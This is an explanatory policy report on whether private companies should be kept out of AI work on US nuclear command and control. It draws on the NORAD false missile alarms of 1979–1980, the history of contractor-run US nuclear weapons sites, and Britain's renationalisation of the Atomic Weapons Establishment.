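# Should private companies be kept out of AI work on nuclear weapons decisions?

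## Who builds nuclear decision systems, and what excluding companies would mean

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of people, sensors, computers and links that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack, inform its leaders and send orders to its nuclear forces. In the United States, the armed forces run this network, but private companies build much of its equipment. Companies that develop general-purpose AI models now sell to the same armed forces, and military commanders want AI to help process warnings, prepare plans and route messages. A government that distrusts this arrangement could keep private companies out of this AI work altogether. Or it could ban particular suppliers, forbid particular uses of AI, or admit companies on strict terms.

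Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, cite estimates that the American nuclear command network has more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, most of which date from the Cold War. The retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, counts over 100 in the Air Force alone. Many of the 200 also serve conventional forces, so a company can end up supplying the nuclear mission through a product it sold for another purpose.

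### One warning, from sensor to president

Suppose a hostile state launches a ballistic missile at the United States. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the engine and send their data to command centres almost at once. When the readings pass a preset threshold, computers generate an alert. According to Saltini and colleagues, American practice requires at least two independent kinds of sensor to detect the missile, so a ground radar or an aircraft must confirm the satellite's reading. A system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment combines the raw data and characterises the threat. Other software calculates each missile's path, probable point of impact and the time left before impact, and analysts compare the tracks with intelligence to judge whether the alarm is genuine. Officers at the National Military Command Center review the result and pass a credible warning to the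 country's leaders.

Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president can consult a reference binder called the Nuclear Decision Handbook, or "Black Book", and software in the military's command centres sets out options and their consequences. After the decision, other software composes an authenticated order, called an Emergency Action Message, which travels by landline and several kinds of radio. Very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten sites reach submerged submarines, and Navy E-6B aircraft can relay the order if an attack has destroyed the ground stations.

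All of this may have to happen during a missile's flight. An intercontinental missile flies for half an hour at most, as the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro pointed out in a January 2025 debate covered in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*. The president would have only part of that time, tens of minutes at best and perhaps far less, according to *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025). Other crises move more slowly, and Shanahan notes that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate. That gives staff time to check a computer's output against other evidence, which they would have almost no time to do after a missile warning.

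### Where AI comes in

US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions. These describe how the president exercises authority, and NC3 is the means of carrying them out, though many writers assign the functions to NC3 itself. Responding to the warning described above involves situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. The other two functions, planning and force management, go on every day.

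Austin Long, a former Joint Staff official now at MIT, sorted the possible uses of AI by function in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The publication also records a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 specialists. The table shows Long's estimates alongside the doctrinal definitions that Shanahan gives.

| Function | What it covers | AI in use or under discussion | Long's estimate of the risk |
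|---|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces | Predicting equipment failures; keeping cryptographic keys up to date | Modest or negligible |
| Planning | Developing and changing plans for nuclear use | Sorting satellite images for targeting (in use); drafting new strike options in a crisis | Towards the low end |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and world events | Combining infrared, radar and intelligence data to assess a possible attack | Modest, compared with today's false-alarm risk |
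| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation on nuclear use | Retrieving information for the president; recommending courses of action | Rises with each step from display to advice; extreme if AI alone decides |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to use, stop, destroy or disable weapons | Rerouting orders through damaged networks; reassigning missiles to targets during an attack | Low for rerouting, high for reassigning |

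Long reaches a mild verdict on early warning by comparing AI with the present semi-automated system. Computers already do much of the work there, as Agahi (2026) also points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, so the fair test is whether AI would produce more false alarms than the current system does. In the Breaking Defense debate, Mineiro argued that every minute software saves in classifying a launch gives the president one more minute. Her opponent, Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied that nobody has training data for a nuclear war. A model might perform well throughout peacetime, lead its operators to trust it, and then fail in the first crisis unlike anything in its data. Psychologists call that misplaced trust automation bias.

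The two sides were partly talking about different tasks. Sensors have recorded many real missile launches, so a model can learn from them what a rocket looks like. There is no comparable record from which it could learn whether an unprecedented pattern of activity means an attack is coming. Scharre's objection is therefore strongest when AI is used to interpret intentions, and much weaker when it only matches a radar track to a heat signature.

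Officers have also proposed AI for the network's communications. At a 2025 symposium that Trevithick attended, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said he expected signals to run in a hundred directions at once, some through links an enemy has compromised. He argued that a human operator could not tell which path was safest, so AI would have to choose. At the same event, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict maintenance needs and analyse cybersecurity trends.

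### Decision support and the launch decision

Decision support means collecting, interpreting or summarising information for the people who decide on the use of nuclear weapons, while the launch decision is the choice itself. Almost everyone in the American debate wants a human to make that choice. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, complains that people misstate this principle as "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications). He considers that version profoundly wrong because he expects AI to help greatly with warning and detection.

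The line between informing a nuclear decision and making it is clear at the extremes but blurred in the middle. Long's essay for the Federation of American Scientists illustrates this with a series of small changes to the Black Book. The first puts the same pages on a tablet, which seems to make little difference. Later changes add three-dimensional displays, then links to other databases, then software that offers facts the president's searches suggest he or she is looking for. In the last, the software recommends courses of action with their advantages and drawbacks, as human advisers do. No single step hands over the decision, but by the last one the software is shaping which options the president considers. A system such as the Soviet Perimetr is at the far extreme because, once switched on and under set conditions, it would enable a launch without further action by the leadership.

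American policy covers part of this middle ground. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's statement of nuclear strategy, promised a "human in the loop" wherever an action is "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons, as quoted by ChinaTalk. Informing a decision is decision support, so the promise covers more than the launch order. Congress has since put its own language on human control into law. But the person in the loop can have very different amounts to do. Neuman described the human's job in nuclear communications as making sure that the data are right, while Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, on the same panel, used the phrase for the president's decision to employ a weapon.

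AI outside the nuclear network can also influence a president. Shanahan's examples are Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that applied computer vision to military imagery, and language models that staff use for mission analysis. An error from either could enter an intelligence assessment and then a nuclear briefing, with nothing to show where it began. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options. Excluding companies or AI from NC3 alone would not stop such errors from reaching the president.

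### What Strategic Command has said in public

US Strategic Command is the military headquarters responsible for nuclear operations and the NC3 enterprise. General Anthony Cotton, its commander until late 2025, often spoke about AI. In October 2024 he said that the command was developing "AI-enabled" tools for decision support under human leadership, but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". A month later, in remarks quoted by Trevithick, he gave the example of a president asking how to carry out an instruction, and said he would rather return with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He denied that his headquarters had, or would ever have, anything like the WOPR, the computer in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

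His 2025 statement to Congress was the command's first with a separate section on NC3 and AI. Saltini and colleagues report that he called AI central to modernising the network and said it would help process data, share information with allies and support decisions, while people kept final authority. Admiral Richard Correll has led the command since December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Salem reported in *STRATCOM* that when Correll opened the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, he listed integrating AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's current tasks, alongside new nuclear forces and a modernised NC3.

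Cotton's example is a form of planning, which Long considers low-risk. But producing options faster can also rush the person who receives them. A panellist at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable argued that slowness is useful in a nuclear crisis because diplomacy through human channels gives both sides room for restraint.

Much less is public about what the military has installed. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Five months later, participants in the roundtable assumed that AI was already in parts of NC3. By September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* said integration was under way but the frameworks for managing it were missing. Some of the disagreement may come from different views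 of where NC3 ends, which determine whether Long's example of AI already in use counts as part of it. In that example, machine learning helps the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency process satellite images, which are then used to target both nuclear and conventional weapons.

Secrecy also keeps outsiders from saying with confidence which models run in which nuclear systems, who supplied them, or what tests they passed. Saltini and colleagues say they had to infer a good deal. For instance, they expect AI in the next version of a Navy data link, although the company developing it does not mention AI in its description. They also treat the work of OpenAI and Anthropic with the nuclear weapons laboratories as a sign that AI is probably entering NC3. That is weak evidence, since the laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not operate the warning network.

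### Who does the work

Military staff set the requirements and operate the equipment. Correll described how the work is divided in his written replies to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. Strategic Command's NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) Enterprise Center issues engineering standards and oversees the overall system, while the armed services and the Pentagon's support agencies provide the individual systems. Air Force Global Strike Command accounts for 68 per cent of the nuclear command and control systems. Space Command runs the missile-warning sensors and the computer system that combines their data. Correll did not want the Enterprise Center to have even limited power to buy systems itself, so a rule excluding companies would mainly affect the services' purchasing offices.

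Those offices buy from traditional defence contractors. Raytheon, part of RTX, makes the AN/TPY-2 missile-defence radar, which uses software to tell warheads from other objects. Northrop Grumman is developing missile-warning satellites for polar orbits, and BAE Systems is developing the Navy data link. These firms build to government specifications, and the government is the main customer for much of this equipment.

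Cloud and data companies are less visible. Since 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have held contracts to sell cloud computing to the Pentagon, and Palantir sells it software for combining intelligence data. Planners have proposed bringing commercial systems into future NC3. The Federation of American Scientists expects this to raise new problems of regulation and reliability. It is hard to tell from public documents how much nuclear staffs already depend on such products.

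Developers of AI models are the newest companies in this field, and their technology has a different origin from that of the older contractors. The US government directed the research that produced nuclear weapons, even when it hired companies to do the work, and states have kept control of the results. Some civilian technology came out of that effort. Early packet switching, the method the internet uses to move data, came from attempts to keep messages moving after a nuclear attack. AI is instead moving from civilian to military use, because private firms pay for most of the research and aim it at commercial customers. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at less than $50 billion, and current investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion. A defence ministry that wants an advanced model will usually adapt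 a product that a company designed for other customers and continues to change.

### Four ways to draw the boundary

A general exclusion keeps all private companies out of a particular kind of nuclear work. For example, a law might allow only soldiers and civil servants to write, train or maintain software that handles missile-warning data. Raytheon would lose that work, as would any AI start-up, and the Air Force would have to hire programmers to replace them. The government would still buy its chips and radars from companies, so someone would have to decide whether the software a radar uses to pick out warheads counts as part of the radar or falls under the ban.

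Under a supplier ban, the government excludes a named company, or companies from named countries, but still buys from others. For example, it might forbid its command centres to install any computer with parts from manufacturers in a rival state.

A functional limit restricts which tasks an AI system may do, regardless of who supplies it. If a president ordered that no AI system may rank the strike options in a nuclear briefing, the order would apply equally to a model from a government laboratory and one from OpenAI. Either model could still help schedule repairs at a missile base.

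Conditional participation allows companies to do this work if they meet set terms. For example, the Air Force might accept a commercial model for comparing radar tracks with satellite data, provided the engineers hold security clearances, the model runs on government computers with no outside connection, and military testers approve each update before it is installed.

A government can combine these. It could ban suppliers from hostile states, set conditions for everyone else and still reserve certain tasks for people. The choice depends on where it thinks the danger lies, and the case for excluding companies draws on several different dangers:

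- Companies profit from selling more of their product, which gives them a reason to play down its faults and to press for uses that nuclear safety does not require.
- A supplier that can restrict, change or withdraw its model gains a hold over a government that has come to depend on it, a fear that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 made concrete.
- AI models still fail in ways that their developers cannot reliably predict, and nuclear warning leaves very little room for error.
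- An enemy who compromises a supplier's staff, code or components may reach a nuclear system through them.
- Companies answer to their owners and customers, and commercial secrecy on top of military secrecy makes it harder for legislators and the public to hold anyone responsible.

Opponents of exclusion reply with three arguments:

- Most of the people who know how to build advanced AI work for companies, so a state that shuts them out may end up with worse systems.
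- State bodies make grave mistakes too, as the US Air Force did in 2007 when it mishandled nuclear weapons and components, so putting an agency in a company's place does not remove the risk.
- Testing a model for false alarms, tampering and odd behaviour takes detailed knowledge of how it works, and its developer usually has more of that knowledge than anyone in government.

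## False missile warnings at NORAD in 1979 and 1980

In November 1979 and June 1980, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) gave false warnings of Soviet missile attacks. Companies had made the computers, the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had chosen them, and government staff had written part of the software. The false warnings are therefore a fairly direct test of the argument that companies' products are too unreliable for nuclear warning.

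NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command, sent warnings from under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and that centre's alternate in Maryland. After the June alarms, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members to investigate. Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the warning satellites and the main radars for submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four posts. Data from the other sensors went through NORAD first.

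When a signal looked suspicious, duty officers discussed it in a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, more senior officers joined a "threat assessment conference". The president would join only a "missile attack conference", and nobody had ever called one.

### The test data of 9 November 1979

According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, shortly before 9 a.m. screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Maryland site showed a massive Soviet strike. The data came from a simulated attack NORAD used for testing, but nothing on the display identified it as a simulation. Staff followed the procedure for a real attack, and the Pentagon's duty officers called a threat assessment conference.

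Officers then compared the display with the sensors. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described what followed in a memo to President Carter, which White House aide Odom passed on in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed inconsistencies. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and the satellites showed no launches. The conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

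By then, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Brown wrote that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, wrote that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown's account is probably more reliable because he wrote it within two weeks of the event and had access to the orders, though he had a reason to reassure Carter.

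The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which accompanies a set of declassified documents, says that simulation software was running on NORAD's computers and its output somehow crossed into the live display. It describes press reports that someone loaded the wrong tape as a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. But NORAD was certainly testing software on the system that issued real warnings. Its officers told Senator Hart that they had asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money for it.

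New safeguards did not keep test data out of the warning system. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more cases the following March. In one, a computer at a new radar site treated a simulated target as real. The next day, an operator at a ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Because NORAD was supervising both tests closely, staff recognised the errors at once and no forces reacted.

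### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The number soon jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose own screens showed nothing. SAC still ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, because in a real attack the aircraft would have only minutes to escape.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the sequence. Six minutes after the first signal, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's display showed 200, and shortly afterwards it showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The Pacific Command's airborne command post then took off,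 as standing procedures required when such a conference was called. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first signal.

Hart and Goldwater found that officers had disbelieved the data within minutes, for three reasons:

- The sensors had detected no missiles.
- The numbers did not follow any pattern that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were seeing different attacks.

At least one warning reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. The National Security Archive quotes the former CIA director Robert Gates, who wrote that a military aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and told him that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates the call to 9 November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980,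 which fits the hour much better.

To find the fault, NORAD kept its computers in the same configuration and added a program meant to catch a repeat. The fault returned on 6 June, the new program missed it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

Investigators traced the trouble to a 46-cent chip in a minicomputer that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. The computer scientist Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, identifies the machine as a Data General product. To show that the lines were open, the minicomputer constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, the machine replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. The messages lacked the standard checks for corrupted data. NORAD's staff could not see the mistake because their screens received the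 data by another route. In July, Brown told Carter that engineers could not make the chip fail again, so it was the most likely cause but not a certain one.

### Who chose the computers, and who got the blame

NORAD's warning computers were part of a modernisation programme called 427M, which by 1981 had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, listed the suppliers in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Honeywell made the main computers, Data General the interface processors and Raytheon the consoles. Ford Aerospace supplied communications hardware and, with System Development Corporation, the communications software. Military and civilian staff wrote the software that processed missile warnings, with some help from contractors.

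NORAD used Honeywell computers because the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs ordered it in 1970 to adopt the standard computers of the military's worldwide command network. NORAD protested, at least about the machines for tracking satellites. According to Borning, the Honeywell line dated from the mid-1960s and was designed mainly for batch processing, in which a computer works through jobs in turn. Missile warning instead requires an immediate response to a constant stream of data. Adapting the standard software took almost a quarter of NORAD's in-house programming resources, and NORAD had to postpone 49 warning requirements because the computers lacked capacity.

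GAO blamed military management for the programme's delays. Four Air Force offices were supervising eight contractors, and only one of those offices was at NORAD. GAO attributed the false alarms to faulty operating procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages.

Hart and Goldwater were more worried about procurement law. The military had to buy warning computers under the same rules as payroll computers, and a typical upgrade took five to seven years. The two men wanted an exemption, although they did not claim that the rules had caused the June alarms. GAO found no link between the law and either the alarms or the delays. Buying the 427M equipment had taken a normal 34 months, and the delays came later, while the Air Force was putting the system into service. The Air Force's own inspector general also blamed the programme's problems mainly on divided management and the compulsory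 computers. This agreement matters because GAO did its review for Representative Jack Brooks, after whom the procurement law is named, which might invite suspicion.

Suppliers received little blame. GAO did report that, after NORAD signed a contract with Ford Aerospace that largely duplicated one the company already had with another Air Force office, the government had trouble checking contractors' charges and holding them to their obligations. Neither investigation established who had left the error check out of the messages.

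### How often the system raised alarms, and what changed

Most alarms were not computer failures. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences that officers held to evaluate what the sensors had picked up:

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Display conferences on possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |

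Officers were therefore evaluating a possible threat to North America about twice a week. NORAD's spokesmen thought computers or communications equipment produced false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept records before June 1980. GAO lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says the alarm did not reach that level.

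Real objects triggered two of the four conferences. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon registered a falling rocket body as a missile launch. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles in an exercise, and one looked as if it might be heading for North America.

After the June alarms, NORAD stopped using attack-format messages to test its communication lines, added error checks and installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts. SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. The Air Force also built a separate test site for $16 million. Approval took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18.

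These changes removed particular causes of error, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events had not stopped. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) reported that, after almost eight years of work, no phase of any of the five further modernisation programmes was in operation.

### An illustration: why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a system catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of quiet periods, and that the chance of a real attack in any period is 1 in 100,000. Over 100 million periods there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the system would catch 990. It would also raise 99,999 false alarms in the quiet periods. The chance that a given alarm is real is then:

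990 ÷ (990 + 99,999) ≈ 1 per cent

The next table shows how that result changes with the quality of the system.

| System | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 990 | 99,999 | 1% |
| Catches every attack | 1,000 | 99,999 | 1% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.01% | 990 | about 10,000 | 9% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.001% | 990 | about 1,000 | 50% |
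| Two independent systems, as first described, must agree | 980 | about 100 | 91% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the original system as 99.9 per cent accurate, because it gives the right answer in that share of periods, but a machine that never raised an alarm would be 99.999 per cent accurate. A buyer therefore needs to know the false-alarm rate and how the vendor measured it. If each period is a day and the vendor claims at most one false alarm in 100,000 quiet days, demonstrating that with 95 per cent confidence would take more than 800 years of operation without a false alarm.

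Simulations can do the same testing faster, but only for conditions that someone thought to include. According to Borning, NORAD's system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty in October 1960, after a radar in Greenland detected the rising moon. Nobody had considered the moon when specifying the system. The same limits would apply to a system built entirely by a government laboratory.

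An alarm's credibility also depends on the political situation. If the chance of attack rose to 1 in 1,000 during a crisis, about half of the original system's alarms would be real. Officers would then be right to take each alarm more seriously, which would make a faulty chip more dangerous. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the scepticism in November 1979 to low tension between the superpowers.

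### Would excluding companies have helped?

Keeping private companies out would probably not have prevented the false warning in November 1979. Test data entered a part of the system that ran software written mostly by government staff. NORAD was testing on live computers because it lacked the money for a separate test computer, and replacing the contractors with civil servants would not have provided that money.

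The June 1980 false alarm is a better case for exclusion, since the chip, the minicomputer and the communications software all came from companies, though chips from a state factory would sometimes fail too. The chip failure caused an alarm because the system sent attack-format messages without checking them for errors. An error check would have caught the false 2s whoever had made the chip. A government design team might have included such a check, but nothing in either investigation suggests it was more likely to.

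Companies also did much of the repair work. Bolt, Beranek and Newman helped design the new error check, and Teledyne Brown audited the software. Honeywell checked its own machines, and Ford Aerospace analysed failures in a segment it had helped build, which was uncomfortably close to self-inspection. That is a reason to have independent engineers examine a supplier's work. The Air Force did this in part by sending the suspect chip to its academy's chemistry laboratory.

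Better testing would have helped to some extent. A separate test site would probably have kept the November data off the live screens. An intermittent fault is harder to find. NORAD's first fix failed, and it later could not get the chip to repeat the fault.

Independent sensors gave officers good grounds to reject the computers' reports within minutes, though they did not prevent any of these alarms, and SAC's crews started their engines in June before anyone had finished checking. This protection depends on the sources being independent. In the illustration, if 1 in 100 of one system's false alarms also appeared in the other, the chance that a joint alarm was real would fall from 91 per cent to about half. Combining several AI models would have the same problem if they shared a flaw.

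Officers also need to see when their sources disagree. In June 1980, the mismatch between screens was one of the clearest signs of a fault. Borning worried in 1987 about software that merged data from many sensors into one picture, because it left people less time to check the results and usually would not show when it had exceeded its limits. An AI system that gave commanders only a single combined assessment could hide disagreements between sources, and a fluent summary from a language model would look much less suspicious than the stray 2s on those screens.

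## Contractors and state ownership in American and British nuclear weapons work

After the Second World War, the United States came close to excluding private companies from work on bombs and reactor fuel, though not on warning computers. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. If a private researcher lawfully made some plutonium, the Commission owned it and paid compensation. Only the Commission could own a plant able to produce enough fissionable material for a bomb within a reasonable time, and nobody could make a nuclear weapon without its authority.

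Congress extended the monopoly to knowledge by creating a category called restricted data, which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, unless the Commission cleared it for release. It also abolished patents on inventions useful only for those weapons and materials. Anyone who disclosed restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

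Although the Act barred companies from owning the nuclear weapons business, it let them do much of the work. The Commission could hire contractors to produce fissionable material in plants that it owned. Contractors had to accept frequent inspections, report on their activities and get permission before subcontracting anything. Their staff could not see restricted data until the FBI had investigated them.

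### Why Congress opened civil nuclear work in 1954

The monopoly on civil uses lasted eight years. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute its end mostly to the Cold War. Officials feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would be first to develop civilian nuclear power and win influence abroad. President Eisenhower wanted to show that the technology had peaceful uses. Companies told Congress in 1953 that they could make no progress while so much of the data stayed secret.

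The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to own reactors under licence and gave them access to technical information. The government kept legal title to nuclear material until Congress revised the law ten years later, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*. The Act did not open weapons to private ownership, and the U.S. Code still makes it a crime to develop or possess an atomic weapon outside the authorised programme.

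Congress relaxed the rules because the technology had acquired commercial and diplomatic value, not because contractors had proved trustworthy. From the start, a government that nationalised military AI would face the same pressure to relax its rules, because a commercial market for AI already exists.

The 1954 Act also gave the Commission a conflict of interest, because it now had to promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. It therefore had a reason to play down risk even though it was a public body with no shareholders. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, and the Commission granted a construction permit despite the reservations of its own safety advisers. Walker and Wellock write that the Commission's priorities gradually damaged its credibility on safety.

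### Government plants, company operators

The 1946 arrangement still applies to weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, oversees eight government-owned sites that contractors run. According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025), the contractors had about 59,000 staff at these sites in fiscal year 2022, while NNSA had about 1,800 federal employees.

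The owners in the table come from the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026), and the fee results come from Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*.

| Site | Main weapons work | Owners of the operating company | Share of available fee earned, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Warhead design, plutonium cores | Battelle, University of California, Texas A&M University | 89% |
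| Lawrence Livermore | Warhead design | Bechtel, University of California, Babcock & Wilcox, Amentum | about 91% |
| Sandia | Design of non-nuclear parts | Honeywell | 92% |
| Kansas City | Making non-nuclear parts | Honeywell | about 92% |
| Pantex | Assembling and dismantling warheads | BWXT, Fluor, SOC, Texas A&M University System | 92% |
| Y-12 | Uranium parts | Bechtel, Leidos, ATK Launch Systems, SOC | about 92% |
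| Savannah River | Tritium, planned plutonium plant | Fluor, Newport News Nuclear | not listed |
| Nevada | Experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion | Honeywell, Jacobs, HII Nuclear | 92% |

The government reimburses an operator's allowable costs and pays a fee, part of which may be fixed. The rest of the fee depends on how NNSA grades the operator at the end of the fiscal year against goals it set before the year began. NNSA's *Y-12 FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026), for example, rates the operator "Excellent" for the year to September 2025.

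Auditors have been much more critical. GAO has had the department's contract and project management on its list of high-risk government activities since 1990, because poor oversight of contractors left the department open to waste and fraud. In August 2023 GAO found that 18 major NNSA construction projects were together $2.1 billion over budget and about ten years late. In December 2024, during the year for which Y-12's operator earned its "Excellent", the department accepted a further six-year delay to a uranium plant there, at an extra cost of up to $3.8 billion. The grade was for the part of the contract that covers running the site, so it may not reflect the construction project. In September 2025 GAO found that no site contractor had a policy that met all 12 GAO steps for estimating the cost of fixed-price construction subcontracts.

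The grading can still cost a contractor money. Savannah River's operator received about $13 million of a possible $32 million in one category of incentives in fiscal 2025, when NNSA judged that it had underperformed on the plutonium plant.

### Do the fees change behaviour?

NNSA's own officials have doubted the value of award fees. In *Evolving the Nuclear Security Enterprise*, Barela, Ho and colleagues (2022) drew on more than 250 interviews, mostly with people inside the weapons complex. They found that the fees did not motivate most of the workforce and often led a site's senior managers to pursue the good score that the corporate board wanted. They also warned of conflicts between the priorities of the parent companies and the organisations running the sites. The one clear benefit was that many more companies bid for the contracts.

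Some of those interviewed stood to benefit from lighter supervision, and the team's other proposals would have given contractors more freedom over pay and approvals. But at every site except one, senior leaders criticised their own employers, saying that the parent companies brought no substantive or lasting benefit.

Barela and colleagues recommended that NNSA plan to end award fees in its operating contracts. NNSA's own review had found that the fees were a weak motive for the people doing the work, but the agency kept them. Its staff told GAO that federal rules would make an entirely fixed fee smaller, and that a smaller fee would be too weak an incentive.

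Los Alamos allows a rough comparison of for-profit and non-profit operators. A for-profit consortium ran the lab for about twelve years until 2018, when NNSA chose a non-profit team, as reported in Defense Daily's *Returning Nuke Weapons Lab to Non-Profit Structure Key in Big Contract Win*. In 2025 the new operator earned a slightly smaller share of its fee than the companies running most other sites, and NNSA criticised it for late and over-budget construction. This does not show that non-profits perform worse, because Los Alamos has unusually difficult plutonium work, but the familiar problem of construction delays and overruns did continue after the profit-seeking owners were removed.

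### The break-in at Y-12

The best-known security failure at these sites also involved both the contractors and the government. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. The Energy Department's inspector general found that guards had responded slowly and important security equipment had gone unrepaired.

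Contractors ran the site and its guard force, so the episode supports those who distrust private operators. But a federal official told the investigators that superiors had instructed staff to assess the contractors' results, not their methods. The government had the right to inspect but chose to do so lightly. Federal guards might have done no better, as the Air Force's lapse in 2007 suggests.

### Britain takes back the Atomic Weapons Establishment

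Britain went further and removed the companies that ran its nuclear weapons work. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) designs, makes and maintains the country's warheads. The Ministry of Defence first hired a contractor to run AWE in 1993 and awarded a 25-year contract to a new consortium in 1999. Lockheed Martin held 51 per cent of the consortium, and Jacobs and Serco held 24.5 per cent each. The ministry kept ownership of the sites.

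Defence secretary Wallace (2020) told Parliament that the arrangement had brought stability but that AWE would return to direct government ownership. When the transfer took effect on 1 July 2021, Wallace (2021) said in *Atomic Weapons Establishment* that it would strengthen the ministry's relationship with AWE and improve management. A 2019 review had also concluded that direct control would give taxpayers better value, according to Shephard Media's *UK MoD says AWE sites to revert to public ownership*.

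There was plenty of evidence of poor value. The National Audit Office's *Managing infrastructure projects on nuclear-regulated sites* (2020) examined MENSA, a new plant for assembling and dismantling warheads. Its forecast cost had risen from £734 million in 2011 to £1,806 million, and the plant was more than six years late. Both AWE and the ministry had failed to oversee the contracts properly and took some time to notice that the design was immature and a subcontractor was performing badly.

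The ministry agreed to a contract under which AWE earned additional fees when work slipped to a later date, which directly supports the profit-motive argument. The National Audit Office did not accuse AWE of causing delays to earn those fees, and some of the deferrals happened because the ministry needed to save money within the year.

The same audit covered a submarine building hall on a BAE Systems site and a reactor-core factory on a Rolls-Royce site. Unlike AWE's, both sites belonged to the companies.

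| Project | Who owned the site | Who operated it | Cost growth by October 2019 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MENSA warhead plant | Ministry of Defence | AWE | 146% | 6.3 years |
| Submarine building hall | BAE Systems | BAE Systems | 116% | 1.7 years |
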